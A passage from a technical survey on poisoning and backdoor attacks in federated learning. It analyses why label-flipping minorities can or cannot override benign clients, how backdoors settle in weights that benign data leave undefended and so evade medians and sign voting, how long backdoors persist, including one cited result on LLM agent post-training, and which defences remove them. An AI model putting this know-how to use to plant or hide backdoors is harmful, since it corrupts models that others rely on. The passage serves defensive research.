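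Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) generalize this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*. They measure the average drift at the optimum, which is how far the combined update would move the global model if training started from the best weights. When clients have quadratic losses with identical curvature, this drift is zero for any number of local steps, even though individual clients' gradients can be arbitrarily large.

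They also measured the drift without attackers on two realistic datasets, one of handwritten characters and one of questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. The clients' individual drifts grew as they took more local steps, but the average drift stayed close to zero. Large updates that cancel out therefore occur in ordinary federated training and do not prove that there was an attack.

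When the curvatures differ, taking several local steps moves the stopping point. *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective* (2021) gives an example with a single weight and two kinds of client, one with twice the curvature of the other. The weight ends up on the side of the flatter loss. Mangold and colleagues show that the shift is, to a first approximation, proportional to the learning rate and to the number of local steps minus one, so it vanishes with a single step. Whether clients take one step or several, their total changes over the round cancel at the stopping point, so the ratio between the groups' average updates stays the same.

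### Clients that train with Adam

In all their experiments, Romandini and colleagues had clients train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. The size of an update therefore doesn't simply reflect the size of the gradient. If each client restarts Adam every round, the first step of the round moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate (0.001 here), however small the gradient. Later steps may partly undo this, but updates to weights on which clients don't disagree may not be as close to zero as the first of the two patterns suggests.

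Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning*, worked out what such optimisers do to the stopping point. If a fixed factor $s_B$ scales the benign clients' steps and $s_M$ the malicious clients' steps, their result for small learning rates becomes, for the one weight,

$$w^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,s_B\,b + \alpha\, s_M\, m}{(1-\alpha)\,s_B + \alpha\, s_M}.$$

Malicious clients have the larger gradients at convergence, so Adam would tend to shorten their steps more. If it halved the malicious steps and left the benign ones unchanged, the weight would settle at 0.65 instead of 0.40. The updates would be +0.035 and −0.082, still in the ratio of 6 to 14, and the gap between them would be 0.12 instead of 0.20. Lowering the learning rate doesn't undo the shift, because the shift depends on the ratio of the factors by which Adam scales the two groups' steps.

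Adam's factors change during training, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They suggest that the disagreement remains under Adam but that its measured size becomes less reliable. Two weights with equally strong conflicts can show different gaps because their past gradients differed. Jebreel and colleagues' image experiments don't settle how much this matters, since their clients used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.

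### Networks that memorise both labels

A more serious objection is that the argument assumes the network cannot distinguish the attackers' images from everyone else's. When clients split a dataset, each picture usually belongs to only one client and has only one label. A large enough network could learn to label dogs "dog" in general and still memorise "cat" for the dogs that the attackers relabelled. Every client's loss and updates would then approach zero, and the two groups would no longer disagree about any weight, even though the model would be poisoned, at least for those pictures.

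Some of Romandini and colleagues' results show that federated networks memorise training data. In one test, they treated a benign client as malicious to see what harm a false alarm would do, and removed its influence from the global model, a ResNet-18. Before the removal, when data were IID, the model correctly classified 98–99% of the client's pictures but only 75–76% of the test pictures. Much of its accuracy on the client's pictures must have come from having trained on them.

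Memorisation was less complete in their label-flipping runs, which used a smaller network. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the poisoned models gave the attackers' answer for 42–60% of the malicious data. A network that could not distinguish the relabelled pictures from the others should nearly always have chosen the majority's label, so a share of 60% points to some memorisation. But the models also failed to learn at least 40% of the false labels, so the malicious clients still had errors to train on.

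Lei and colleagues argue that a single model generally cannot fit all clients perfectly when their optima differ. In the one-weight example, the average loss cannot fall below $\tfrac{h}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)(b-m)^2$, which is $0.42h$ with the numbers above. Their general inequality is weaker because the part that depends on the distances between optima can fall to zero when all the optima lie equally far from their centre.

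Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They trained four networks, from a small text classifier to the language model DeepSeek-R1-32B, on clients' data with increasingly different mixes of classes. As the mixes diverged, ResNet-18's remaining loss on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.21 to 1.18, and DeepSeek's on a set of language tasks rose from 0.42 to 1.62. So even very large networks didn't fit every client's data in practice. None of these clients had false labels, and the researchers can't tell from the loss alone whether a perfect fit was impossible or training had failed to find one.

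In Sattler and colleagues' experiment, the contradictory clients were still sending conflicting updates after 1,000 rounds, so memorisation is not inevitable, at least for a modest network on MNIST. It is a real possibility for a large network with few false labels, and longer training could then make poisoned weights harder to find. The groups would first become easier to separate as their common updates faded, then harder as the network memorised the attackers' images one by one.

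## When a minority cannot reverse the majority

Benign and malicious clients can keep pulling a weight in opposite directions indefinitely, even after the weight has settled. Romandini and colleagues expect it to settle in the benign clients' favor, because the model has learned mostly from them. In the one-weight example, with 30% attackers, the benign clients' loss was lowest at 1 and the attackers' at −1. The weight settled at 0.4, closer to the benign clients' optimum.

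Stating this claim exactly requires a point at which the model's behaviour changes. Let that point be zero, so that a positive weight leads to the correct answer and a negative one to the attackers' answer. The claim is then that a malicious minority can shift a contested weight but can't change its sign. This requires more than α being below one half. The size of the attackers' updates must be limited, the benign clients must push the weight in a reasonably consistent direction, and they must be the majority among the clients whose data affect it. Each of these conditions can fail even when most clients are benign.

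### An average is not a vote

Suppose the attackers' loss is lowest at −5 instead of −1, and nothing else changes. Under plain averaging, the weight settles at

$$w^* = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-5) = -0.8.$$

Six malicious clients have reversed the weight's sign, despite fourteen benign ones. The weight is still closer to the benign optimum (1.8 away) than to the malicious one (4.2 away), but that doesn't preserve the benign behaviour if the behaviour changes at zero. In this model, the weight is always closer to the benign optimum when α is below one half. It stays positive only if the malicious optimum is less than (1 − α)/α times as far from zero as the benign one. This factor is 2.3 for six attackers among 20 clients, but only 1.2 for nine.

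The minority outweighs the majority because the gradient of a parabola grows with distance from its minimum. When the weight is at zero, each benign client's update would raise it by 0.1, while each attacker's would lower it by 0.5. Attackers who tamper with their updates don't need such a loss, since one oversized update can outweigh all the others in an average. Many servers limit the size of updates for this reason.

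### Why cross-entropy limits the pull

Attackers who only flip labels can't produce updates this large, because they train with the same cross-entropy loss as everyone else, which keeps the error at each output neuron between −1 and 1. Suppose again that all clients hold images of one class that the network cannot tell apart, and that the attackers have relabelled all of theirs. When the network gives the correct and the false class a probability of 0.5 each, the error at the correct neuron is −0.5 for a benign client and +0.5 for an attacker. These errors are equal in size, so the larger group decides the direction of the combined update.

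With 14 benign clients and 6 attackers, the average update raises the correct class's score by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, times the learning rate. The correct class's probability keeps rising until it reaches the balance point of 1 − α, where α is the attackers' share of clients. Here the balance point is 0.7. It is above one half whenever α is below one half, so the network predicts the correct class. The attackers can't increase their influence as they could by moving their optimum from −1 to −5, because a false label can't produce an error larger than 1.

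The gradient for a weight also contains the feature that the weight multiplies, so the features need a limit too. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that in softmax regression, which is in effect a network with only an output layer, the gradient from one example is never more than twice as long as its feature vector, whatever the label. Flipping a label does not change the features, so this limit stays the same. The paper also proves that label poisoning has a bounded effect under plain averaging. After long training, the squared gradient of the benign clients' loss is at most of the order of $\alpha^2 A^2$, where $A$ is the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and the benign average.

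This result limits the damage, but it holds for every α below 1, including a malicious majority, so it can't by itself show that a benign majority prevails. For deeper networks, where training also changes the features, Peng and colleagues rely on measurement. $A$ stayed bounded when they trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten clients.

A bounded shift can still reduce accuracy considerably. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 40 clients, two of which replaced every label with nine minus that label. Accuracy under plain averaging was 76.8%, compared with 88.0% without the attack. For a convolutional network with one malicious client out of ten, it was 77.3% instead of 94.3%.

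These losses are larger than the calculation above might suggest, but they don't contradict it. The calculation applies to images that the network cannot tell apart. Real images of a digit vary, and a small shift can change the network's answer for images that already resemble another digit. The logistic regression may also not have converged, since the same kind of model reached 91.8% without attackers in another of Yin and colleagues' experiments.

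### A median on the same weight

Yin and colleagues also tested the coordinate-wise median, in which the server sorts the clients' updates for each weight separately and takes the middle value. If all benign clients are identical, 14 of the 20 values are the same, so both middle values are benign whatever the six attackers send. The weight therefore stops changing only where the benign update is zero.

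| Aggregation rule | Attackers' optimum | Weight settles at | Benign update | Malicious update | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | 0.4 | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0.2 |
| Mean | −5 | −0.8 | +0.18 | −0.42 | 0.6 |
| Median | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.2 |
| Median | −5 | 1 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.6 |

The median keeps the weight at the benign optimum, but the gap between the two groups' average updates is the same under both rules. Only each group's share of the gap changes. Since the benign update is zero, the two averages no longer have opposite signs, so the weight is no longer contested in the strict sense. A server that ranks weights by the squared difference between the groups would still give it the same score.

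In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the median raised the attacked logistic regression's accuracy to 87.2%, close to the clean result. The convolutional network reached 87.4%, still about 7 points below its clean result. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Hammer and Anvil* that backdoors can succeed even under rules that limit each client's influence.

Real benign clients differ from one another, which weakens the median's protection. Suppose each client's update varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the earlier example of sampling noise, and the attackers' optimum is again −1. The two groups' averages differ by only 0.2, so their updates overlap heavily and the median no longer falls among benign updates alone. The weight then settles at about 0.4, as it would under the mean.

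Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Peng and colleagues prove that with 30% attackers, no aggregation rule can guarantee an error below 0.75 times the distance between the most unusual benign update and the benign average. When the benign clients are identical, that distance is zero and the median recovers their update exactly. The first half of the claim, that a minority may shift a weight, therefore follows from ordinary variation among benign clients.

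Yin and colleagues do prove a guarantee for the median, but it doesn't cover a federation of twenty that trains a neural network. It requires α plus two terms for sampling noise to be below one half. Leaving out a logarithmic factor that normally makes it larger, one of those terms is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N(1-\alpha)}},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $N$ the number of clients. For 1.7 million weights, 20 clients and α = 0.3, it is about 350. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the median may work anyway, as it partly did with ten clients and a convolutional network.

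### How often benign clients get the direction right

A server can ignore the size of updates. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which each client sends only the sign of its gradient for each weight. The server then moves the weight by a fixed step in the direction that most clients favour. The most an attacker can do is cast its one vote on each weight for the wrong direction.

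Benign clients also vote the wrong way sometimes, because they calculate their gradients from small random batches. Let $p$ now stand for the chance that a benign client gets the sign of the true gradient right. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, consider the worst case, in which the attackers know the true gradient and always vote against it. All correct votes then come from benign clients, who cast a share $(1-\alpha)p$ on average. This share has to exceed one half, which gives

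$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

| Chance that a benign client votes correctly | Tolerated malicious share, below | Attackers tolerated among 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 7 |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 3 |
| 0.51 | 2.0% | 0 |

To withstand six attackers, each of the 14 benign clients must be right more than 71% of the time. With nine attackers and 11 benign clients, that threshold rises to 91%.

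Bernstein and colleagues had reached a more favourable limit of one half for any $p$ above one half. Their attackers may invert or randomise their own gradient estimates but don't know the true gradient. When such an attacker inverts a wrong estimate, it casts a correct vote by accident. Clients that flip labels are probably closer to this case than to the worst one, because their votes are also based on random batches.

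The value of $p$ depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $S$, the size of the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. Mengoli and colleagues show that if the noise is symmetric and has a single peak, then

$$p \ge \frac12 + \frac{S}{2\sqrt{4+S^2}}.$$

As the gradient vanishes, which normally happens by the end of training, $S$ goes to zero and the guaranteed value of $p$ falls to one half. Benign votes become little better than random, and a few coordinated attackers can decide the result. Bernstein and colleagues measured $S$ for every weight while they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. By about the 40th pass over the data, it had fallen below 1.15 for all of them. At 1.15, their bound guarantees a $p$ of 5/6, enough to tolerate just under 40% attackers in the worst case. The guarantee was weaker than that on every weight for the rest of training.

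The assumption about the noise also matters. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, a gradient estimate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The true gradient is the average, +4.1, but 90% of votes are negative, so the majority would move this weight the wrong way even without attackers.

Momentum helps when the problem is noise. Each client votes with a running average of its gradients, for example 90% of the previous average plus 10% of the new gradient. Averaging partly cancels random errors but preserves the true gradient, which usually changes slowly. In the one-weight example with a noise level of 0.4, the average benign update at a weight of zero is 0.1, so $S$ is 0.25. If the noise is normally distributed, $p$ is about 0.60 and the tolerated share is below 17%. Six attackers who always vote to lower the weight would push it below zero. If errors in different rounds are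 independent, 90% momentum reduces the noise to about 23% of its original level, which raises $p$ to 0.86 and the tolerated share to 42%.

The gradient is zero at the benign clients' optimum, so averaging cannot give them a clear direction there. They don't need one, because as the attackers pull the weight away from 1, the benign gradient grows and $p$ rises with it until the votes balance. With momentum, the votes balance at about 0.5, so the six attackers shift the weight without reversing it. Without momentum, the balance point would be about −1.3, beyond even the attackers' own optimum, if the attackers kept voting the same way.

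Larger batches also reduce noise, and Mengoli and colleagues' experiments with 27 clients on MNIST fit this explanation. Training with batches of 64 images failed to converge when more than 33% of the clients were malicious, while training with batches of 512 converged with up to 48% (13 of the 27). They ran each setting only once, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but the difference is large. Bernstein and colleagues used momentum to train a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with seven machines. The network still learned when three of the machines inverted their votes, although training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate.

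### Which clients to count

Even when a clear majority of clients are benign, too few of them may hold the class under attack. If attackers relabel sevens as ones, a benign client without any sevens can do little to defend the correct label. Jebreel and colleagues therefore define their threat model by the clients that hold the source class, which is sevens in this example. For IID and mildly non-IID data, they assume that attackers make up at most half of those clients.

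In one test, each of 100 clients held images of a single digit. Ten clients had sevens, and four of the ten relabelled them as ones. These attackers were 4% of the federation but 40% of the clients with sevens. Two more attackers would have raised those shares to 6% and 60%. If the sevens all looked alike to the network and no other images affected the result, the probability the network gives to the correct label would then fall from 0.6 to 0.4. In practice, the other 90 clients also work against the benign clients, because none of their images are sevens and training on them lowers the score for seven.

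For data this uneven, Jebreel and colleagues instead require that there be fewer attackers than clients with the target class. This is a condition for detecting the attack rather than resisting it. Their defence groups similar updates into two clusters and discards the smaller one. A client that labels sevens as ones sends an update resembling those of clients that really have ones. Six attackers could therefore outnumber the four benign clients with sevens and still form the smaller cluster, if more than six clients really have ones.

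No rule that uses only the updates can guarantee the right result once half of the clients that hold a class are malicious. Peng and colleagues prove this limit for a whole federation by comparing two cases. Suppose ten clients send 0, ten send 1, and only one of these groups is benign. The right answer is the benign group's value, but the server receives the same numbers whichever group is benign. It must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. The same reasoning applies to 20 clients that hold a class within a larger federation, if the other clients' data reveal nothing about that class.

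Sometimes the only clients that matter are those holding a particular picture, because a network can memorise false labels for pictures that no benign client holds. In Romandini and colleagues' experiments on IID data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the attackers were always a minority, but the poisoned models still predicted the attackers' labels for 58–73% of the malicious data.

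Adding attackers also did not always make the attack more successful. When their number rose from six to nine of the 20 clients, the share of malicious data that received the attackers' intended answer rose from 58% to 69% on Fashion-MNIST but fell from 60% to 42% on CIFAR-10.

### A theorem without a bound

Romandini and colleagues propose a method that sets the most divergent weights to zero. Their Theorem 1 states that the method "effectively removes the influence of multiple malicious clients" as long as those clients are a minority, at most $\lfloor (N-1)/2 \rfloor$ of $N$. For 20 clients, the limit is nine.

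The proof has three steps. First, because benign clients are the majority, the server can detect the malicious ones. Second, benign updates at convergence are small and consistent, while malicious updates conflict with them. Third, the server removes the malicious influence by removing the weights on which the two groups differ most.

The first step reverses Romandini and colleagues' assumption that current detection methods fail when most clients are malicious. That assumption doesn't imply that the methods succeed when most clients are benign, as the overlapping ResNet18 updates in Jebreel and colleagues' experiments showed. The second step relies on the same visible divergence as the method itself, and memorisation could remove that divergence.

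The theorem also quantifies nothing except the number of clients. It doesn't define "effectively", and it gives no bound on how much malicious influence remains, how large the gap must be compared with the noise, or how many weights the server must remove. By contrast, Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median bounds the distance between the trained weights and the best ones, with terms for the malicious share, the number of clients and the amount of data. Its conditions are too strict for most neural networks, but a reader can check whether a given federation meets them.

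The proof also relies on the benign majority to create the divergence that the server looks for. In the one-weight balance, however, the gap between the two groups' updates doesn't depend on which group is larger. With 12 attackers among 20 clients, the weight in the original example would settle at −0.2 under plain averaging. The attackers would have reversed its sign, but the two groups' updates would still differ by 0.2. A server given the identities of the malicious clients, as Romandini and colleagues assume elsewhere, could compare the groups just as well.

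## How a minority can plant a backdoor without winning the conflict

A benign majority protects a weight only if changing it would make the model worse on the majority's own data. In Romandini and colleagues' tests, six attackers planted a backdoor without having to overpower the 14 benign clients. The benign clients had no images with the trigger, so their updates did little to counteract what the attackers trained the model to do with it.

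As with flipped labels, the outcome depends on the malicious share of the clients that hold the relevant images. Only malicious clients hold images with the trigger, so their share is 100% for those images, even if only one client in 20 is malicious. If the network can distinguish triggered images from ordinary ones, the probability of the correct label can therefore fall to zero on triggered images while ordinary images are still labeled correctly.

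### Undefended weights

The output layer shows how benign clients can be nearly indifferent to a weight. Differentiating the gradient for an output weight, $(p_i - y_i)h_j$, once more gives the curvature:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_{ij}^2} = p_i(1-p_i)\,h_j^2.$$

The curvature of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the square of the feature the weight multiplies. If a white patch in the corner of an image makes that feature ten times as strong as ordinary images do, and the predicted probabilities are the same, the attackers' curvature is 100 times the benign clients'. A weight is undefended when its value hardly affects the benign clients' loss, so they do not push it back.

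The other factor, $p_i(1-p_i)$, also shrinks as the network becomes confident, from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. This flatness is less useful to an attacker, because the curvature rises again once a change to the weight makes the network less sure of benign images. If the feature is zero on every benign image, the loss on those images stays flat whatever value the weight takes.

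### The balance with unequal curvature

In the one-weight example, both groups had the same curvature. If the benign curvature is $h_B$ and the malicious curvature $h_M$, the weight settles at

$$w^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)h_B\,b + \alpha h_M\,m}{(1-\alpha)h_B + \alpha h_M},$$

and the size of the gap between the two groups' updates at that point is

$$|\Delta_B-\Delta_M| = \frac{\eta\,h_B h_M\,|b-m|}{(1-\alpha)h_B + \alpha h_M}.$$

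The table keeps the earlier values ($\alpha = 0.3$, $b = 1$, $m = -1$, $\eta = 0.1$) and a malicious curvature of 1.

| Benign curvature | Weight settles at | Benign update | Malicious update | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.0600 | −0.1400 | 0.2000 |
| 0.1 | −0.62 | +0.0162 | −0.0378 | 0.0541 |
| 0.01 | −0.95 | +0.0020 | −0.0046 | 0.0065 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most completely poisoned weight can be the one with the least disagreement, because as the benign curvature falls, the weight moves closer to the attackers' optimum and the disagreement shrinks. With a benign curvature of 0.01, the weight is almost at the attackers' optimum, and the disagreement is about a thirtieth of its size in the first row. In Romandini and colleagues' ranking, this weight would score more than 900 times lower than the one that the benign clients successfully defended.

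Attackers also need far fewer clients. At a benign curvature of 0.01, the weight becomes negative if more than about 1% of clients are malicious. A single attacker among 20 clients would pull it to −0.68.

The gap can be larger early in the attack. Suppose the model has converged without attackers, so the weight is 1, and six clients then start poisoning. Their first updates are −0.2 and the benign ones are zero, so the gap is 0.2. The weight passes zero after about 23 rounds, when the gap is still about 0.1. The gap then fades as the attackers have less reason to push the weight further. A server that compares updates early in the attack could see a clear signal that has almost disappeared by convergence.

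### Why medians and votes offer little protection

Benign updates to an undefended weight usually scatter around zero. If six of 20 clients are attackers and submit the lowest values, they move the median down in every round, and nothing systematically pulls the weight back up. The median would block them if the benign updates were exactly zero, because 14 of the 20 values would then be zero.

Sign voting has the same weakness. On an undefended weight, benign votes are nearly random, so the vote can tolerate almost no malicious clients. With 14 random votes and six that are always "down", the weight goes down in 91% of rounds and up in 3%, with ties in the rest. If only two of the 20 voters were attackers, the weight would still go down in 59% of rounds and up in 24%, enough for a steady downward drift.

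Experimental results match this calculation. Ozdayi and colleagues measured a backdoor success rate of 100% under both the median and sign voting when 10% of clients were corrupt. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) tested the median with four attackers among ten clients on four image datasets. With IID data, the backdoor worked on 97–100% of triggered images, about as often as under plain averaging.

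### What later benign training leaves in place

A backdoor can persist after the disagreement between clients ends. Suppose the attackers leave when the weight is −0.95. The remaining clients are all benign, so there is no longer a gap between groups. They would bring the weight back above zero in seven rounds if the curvature were 1, but would need about 670 rounds if it were 0.01.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, worked out the general case. They define the attack's effect, $\delta_t$, as the difference between the weights the model would have had without the attack and the weights it has. After the attackers stop, benign clients train from a slightly different starting point, and the question is how much of that difference survives. If clients have equal amounts of data and take one step per round, the answer to a first approximation is

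$$\delta_t = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_{t-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the Hessian of the benign loss (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged over the clients in the round. Each diagonal entry of $H$ is the curvature of the loss along one weight. When clients take several local steps, each client contributes a product of such factors, one per step, and the server averages the products. The derivation does not depend on the attackers' goal, so it applies to backdoors and other targeted attacks.

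Suppose an attack shifts two weights by 1 each, and the benign loss has curvature 1 in the first weight and 0 in the second. With $\eta = 0.1$, each round of benign training multiplies the first shift by 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged. The first shift falls to 0.35 after 10 rounds and 0.005 after 50, while the second stays at 1. In general, the part of $\delta$ that survives unchanged lies in the kernel of $H$, the set of directions in which the benign loss has no curvature.

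A flat direction can involve more than one weight. Suppose the benign loss depends only on the sum of two weights, and an attacker raises the first by 1. Benign clients restore the sum by lowering both weights by 0.5. This leaves the first weight 0.5 above its original value and the second 0.5 below, where the benign gradient is zero. Benign clients would reverse a change to either weight if the other were held fixed, but the attack still leaves a lasting change in both, including the one the attacker never touched. A method that examines weights one at a time could miss this change.

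### Sun and colleagues' measurements and defence

To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with 100 devices, five of them malicious. Ten devices took part in each round. In occasional attack rounds, all five malicious devices joined five benign ones, so the attack was much stronger than if only 5% of the participants had been malicious. The attackers wanted the model to misclassify particular images that no benign device held, and they used no trigger.

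The researchers then measured the product $H\delta$, which is near zero when the attack's effect lies in flat directions. The product was 3.56 after the first attack, in round 5, and benign training quickly undid the damage. In later attack rounds it never exceeded 0.07, and the damage remained until the next attack.

This fits the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. A network in round 5 is still learning, while a trained one classifies most benign images with high confidence and so has low curvature in many directions. A random change to the weights might also have given a small product late in training, and Sun and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their second run is more convincing, because the product in round 5 was 1.06 instead of 3.56 and the damage from that attack lasted longer.

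The defence runs on the benign clients because the server has no access to the Hessian. After each local training step, a client measures how much each weight's update differs from its previous one. A small difference suggests low curvature, so the client adds random noise to that weight. The noise has no preferred direction and doesn't return the weight to its benign value. It presumably works by disrupting the particular combination of changes that a planted misclassification depends on.

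With one target image, the defence brought the model's confidence in the false label below 50% within one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. With the median, confidence was still not below 50% after ten rounds. With ten target images, the attack was easier to undo, and models trained with the median recovered by themselves in five to eight rounds. Sun and colleagues suggest that ten images need more of the weight space than one, so their whole effect is harder to fit into flat directions.

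They also prove a guarantee called "certified robustness", but it is weaker than its name suggests. It gives a minimum for how far the attack's effect moves from its value just after the attack, but doesn't show that the effect moves towards zero.

### Neurons that are inactive on clean data

A server can also find undefended weights without comparing clients. Ding and colleagues build on earlier findings that a trigger activates neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images. Their server runs a small clean dataset, with 20 to 60 images per class, through the finished model and records the average activation of each input to one fully connected layer. For the weakest inputs, it flips the sign of the change that training made to the attached weights, so a weight that started at 0.1 and ended at 0.6 becomes −0.4. It then does the same for progressively stronger inputs until accuracy on the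 clean data drops by more than a set tolerance, which is at most 3.5 percentage points.

Pruning, the more familiar alternative to reversing the changes, sets the same weights to zero. Both methods worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 with IID data, the backdoor still worked on 15–84% of triggered images after pruning, depending on the target class. After reversal, it worked on at most 0.3%, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

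Shared neurons may explain the difference. Suppose a trigger adds 3 to the target class's score through a silent neuron and 2 through a neuron that ordinary images also use. Pruning the silent neuron leaves 2. If the silent neuron's weight started near zero, reversing it changes the total to −3 + 2 = −1, so the trigger lowers the target class's score. Clean images barely activate the silent neuron, so reversing it hardly affects them.

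This approach needs no list of malicious clients and worked in tests with up to half of the clients malicious. But it needs clean data on the server, which Romandini and colleagues' threat model rules out. It also depends on the trigger using features that are rare in clean images, because a racing stripe or another ordinary detail may activate neurons that are also needed to classify clean images.

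*TrojanDam* (2025) instead activates idle neurons during training. Training a model on a mixture of ordinary data and unrelated images reduced the number of neurons with near-zero gradients on the ordinary data by more than half. In principle, this turns undefended weights into defended ones. However, a near-zero gradient is an imperfect sign that a weight is undefended, because a well-defended weight also has no gradient at its best value.

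### How long backdoors last

Many published success rates don't measure whether a backdoor persists. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) distinguishes success during an attack, which it calls exposure, from success after the last malicious update. Of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors it reviewed, 12 reported no results for a period without attackers.

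In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured both under the same conditions. They used 100 clients with non-IID data, 10% of them malicious, and selected ten at random each round. The attackers poisoned an already converged model for 300 rounds, and training then continued for 300 rounds without them. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of those later rounds in which it still worked more than half the time. These are their results for CIFAR-10.

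| Trigger | Peak success, averaging | Lifespan, averaging | Peak success, median | Lifespan, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 70.5% | 263 | 90.9% | 6 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 46.1% | 0 | 54.7% | 0 |
| Unusual images | 50.5% | 0 | 99.5% | 26 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 98.2% | 299 | 100% | 92 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 100% | 299 |

A backdoor can have a lifespan of zero without fading. Under averaging, the split pattern's success never reached 50%, so its lifespan would be zero even if its success never changed afterwards. The difference between the averaging and median columns may also have more than one cause. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate makes a fixed-pattern backdoor stronger during the attack and shorter-lived afterwards, the same trend as in the first row.

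IBA's trigger (last row) reached up to 60% success before the attackers had poisoned the model, because the optimisation had found a pattern that a clean model already associates with the target class. Some of this backdoor's persistence therefore doesn't come from poisoned weights, and comparing clients could not trace that part to any of them.

Other recent attacks have lasted longer still. *FedSurrogate*, among other works, describes attacks that exploit undefended weights. In *SPA* (2025), a backdoor kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack, while most older attacks faded quickly. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), Kaur, Mohan and colleagues trained a model to detect anomalies in surveillance video with four clients, one of them malicious. The backdoor from their less conspicuous attack stayed above 25% success for an average of 336 rounds after the attack ended. Attacks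 with a stronger initial effect didn't always last longer. In one setting, an attack with a higher peak fell below 25% after 53 rounds, while a weaker one took 250.

Backdoors can also survive clean training outside federated learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one size of language model and 49% in another. After 150 further steps of clean reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%.

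Benign clients' settings strongly affect how long a backdoor lasts. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* examined four attacks and found that raising the benign learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the longest lifespans by 87–100%. A tenfold increase in weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, cut them by 62–100%. The recursion predicts effects of roughly this size. Weight decay adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so the component along a flat direction shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step instead of staying constant. Ten times as much decay should therefore make the backdoor fade about ten times as fast.

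The same work shows how an evaluation can exaggerate a backdoor's persistence. In the original tests of A3FL, the benign clients' learning rate dropped sharply when the attack began. Keeping it constant at 0.02 shortened the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%, although accuracy on clean images also fell by up to 9.7%.

### What the size of the gap reveals

Fenaux and colleagues classify backdoors by the distance between the average update expected from benign clients and the average expected from malicious ones. They argue that detection and robust aggregation work best when this distance is large, while fine-tuning on a little clean data works best when it is small. Defences that rely on only one of these approaches can miss backdoors at intermediate distances. Attackers who adapted to 13 existing defences broke them with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with one.

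In the unequal-curvature example, the distance falls from 0.2 at the start of the attack, when the weight is still benign, to 0.0065 at the end, when it is almost fully poisoned. This complicates the scheme, because a small distance can mean either a weak attack or a finished one. Fine-tuning may not remove a finished attack, since clean data on the server leave the same weights undefended as clean data on the clients do. Fenaux and colleagues did use fine-tuning with high learning rates to remove a simple backdoor that one client among 20 had planted in ResNet18. Higher rates speed up the return of weakly defended weights, but in the recursion they have no effect on a weight with zero curvature.

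An update's direction can remain informative when its size no longer is. At a benign curvature of 0.01, the two groups' updates are tiny but still have opposite signs. *FedSurrogate* compares the directions of clients' updates layer by layer in every round, ignoring their length, to choose where to look for attackers. The full defence kept backdoor success below 2.1% in its tests, which included an attack that places the backdoor in rarely updated weights. Noise limits this advantage because a random error larger than the update can reverse its sign.

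Romandini and colleagues rely on the size of the difference. The backdoors in their CIFAR-10 tests did not fully succeed, so the attackers still had errors to train on. If the backdoors had reached 100% success with high confidence, the attackers' updates would have contained much less for the server to detect.

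## Locating poisoned weights by comparing updates

A server that suspects poisoning needs to find out which clients are malicious and which weights they have poisoned. Excluding the attackers prevents further poisoning but doesn't undo the changes they have already made to the model. A list of suspicious weights doesn't identify the attackers either, because benign clients train nearly all of the same weights.

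Three procedures that compare clients' updates differ in what the server must know and in what they return.

| Procedure | What the server needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Jebreel and colleagues | Each client's output-layer update, and a rough idea of how much clients' data differ | Clients to exclude from this round |
| Romandini and colleagues | Each client's model from one round, and a list of malicious clients | Weights to set to zero |
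| Ozdayi and colleagues | Each client's update, and a threshold for agreement | For each weight, whether to apply or reverse the step |

### Clustering the output layer to find clients

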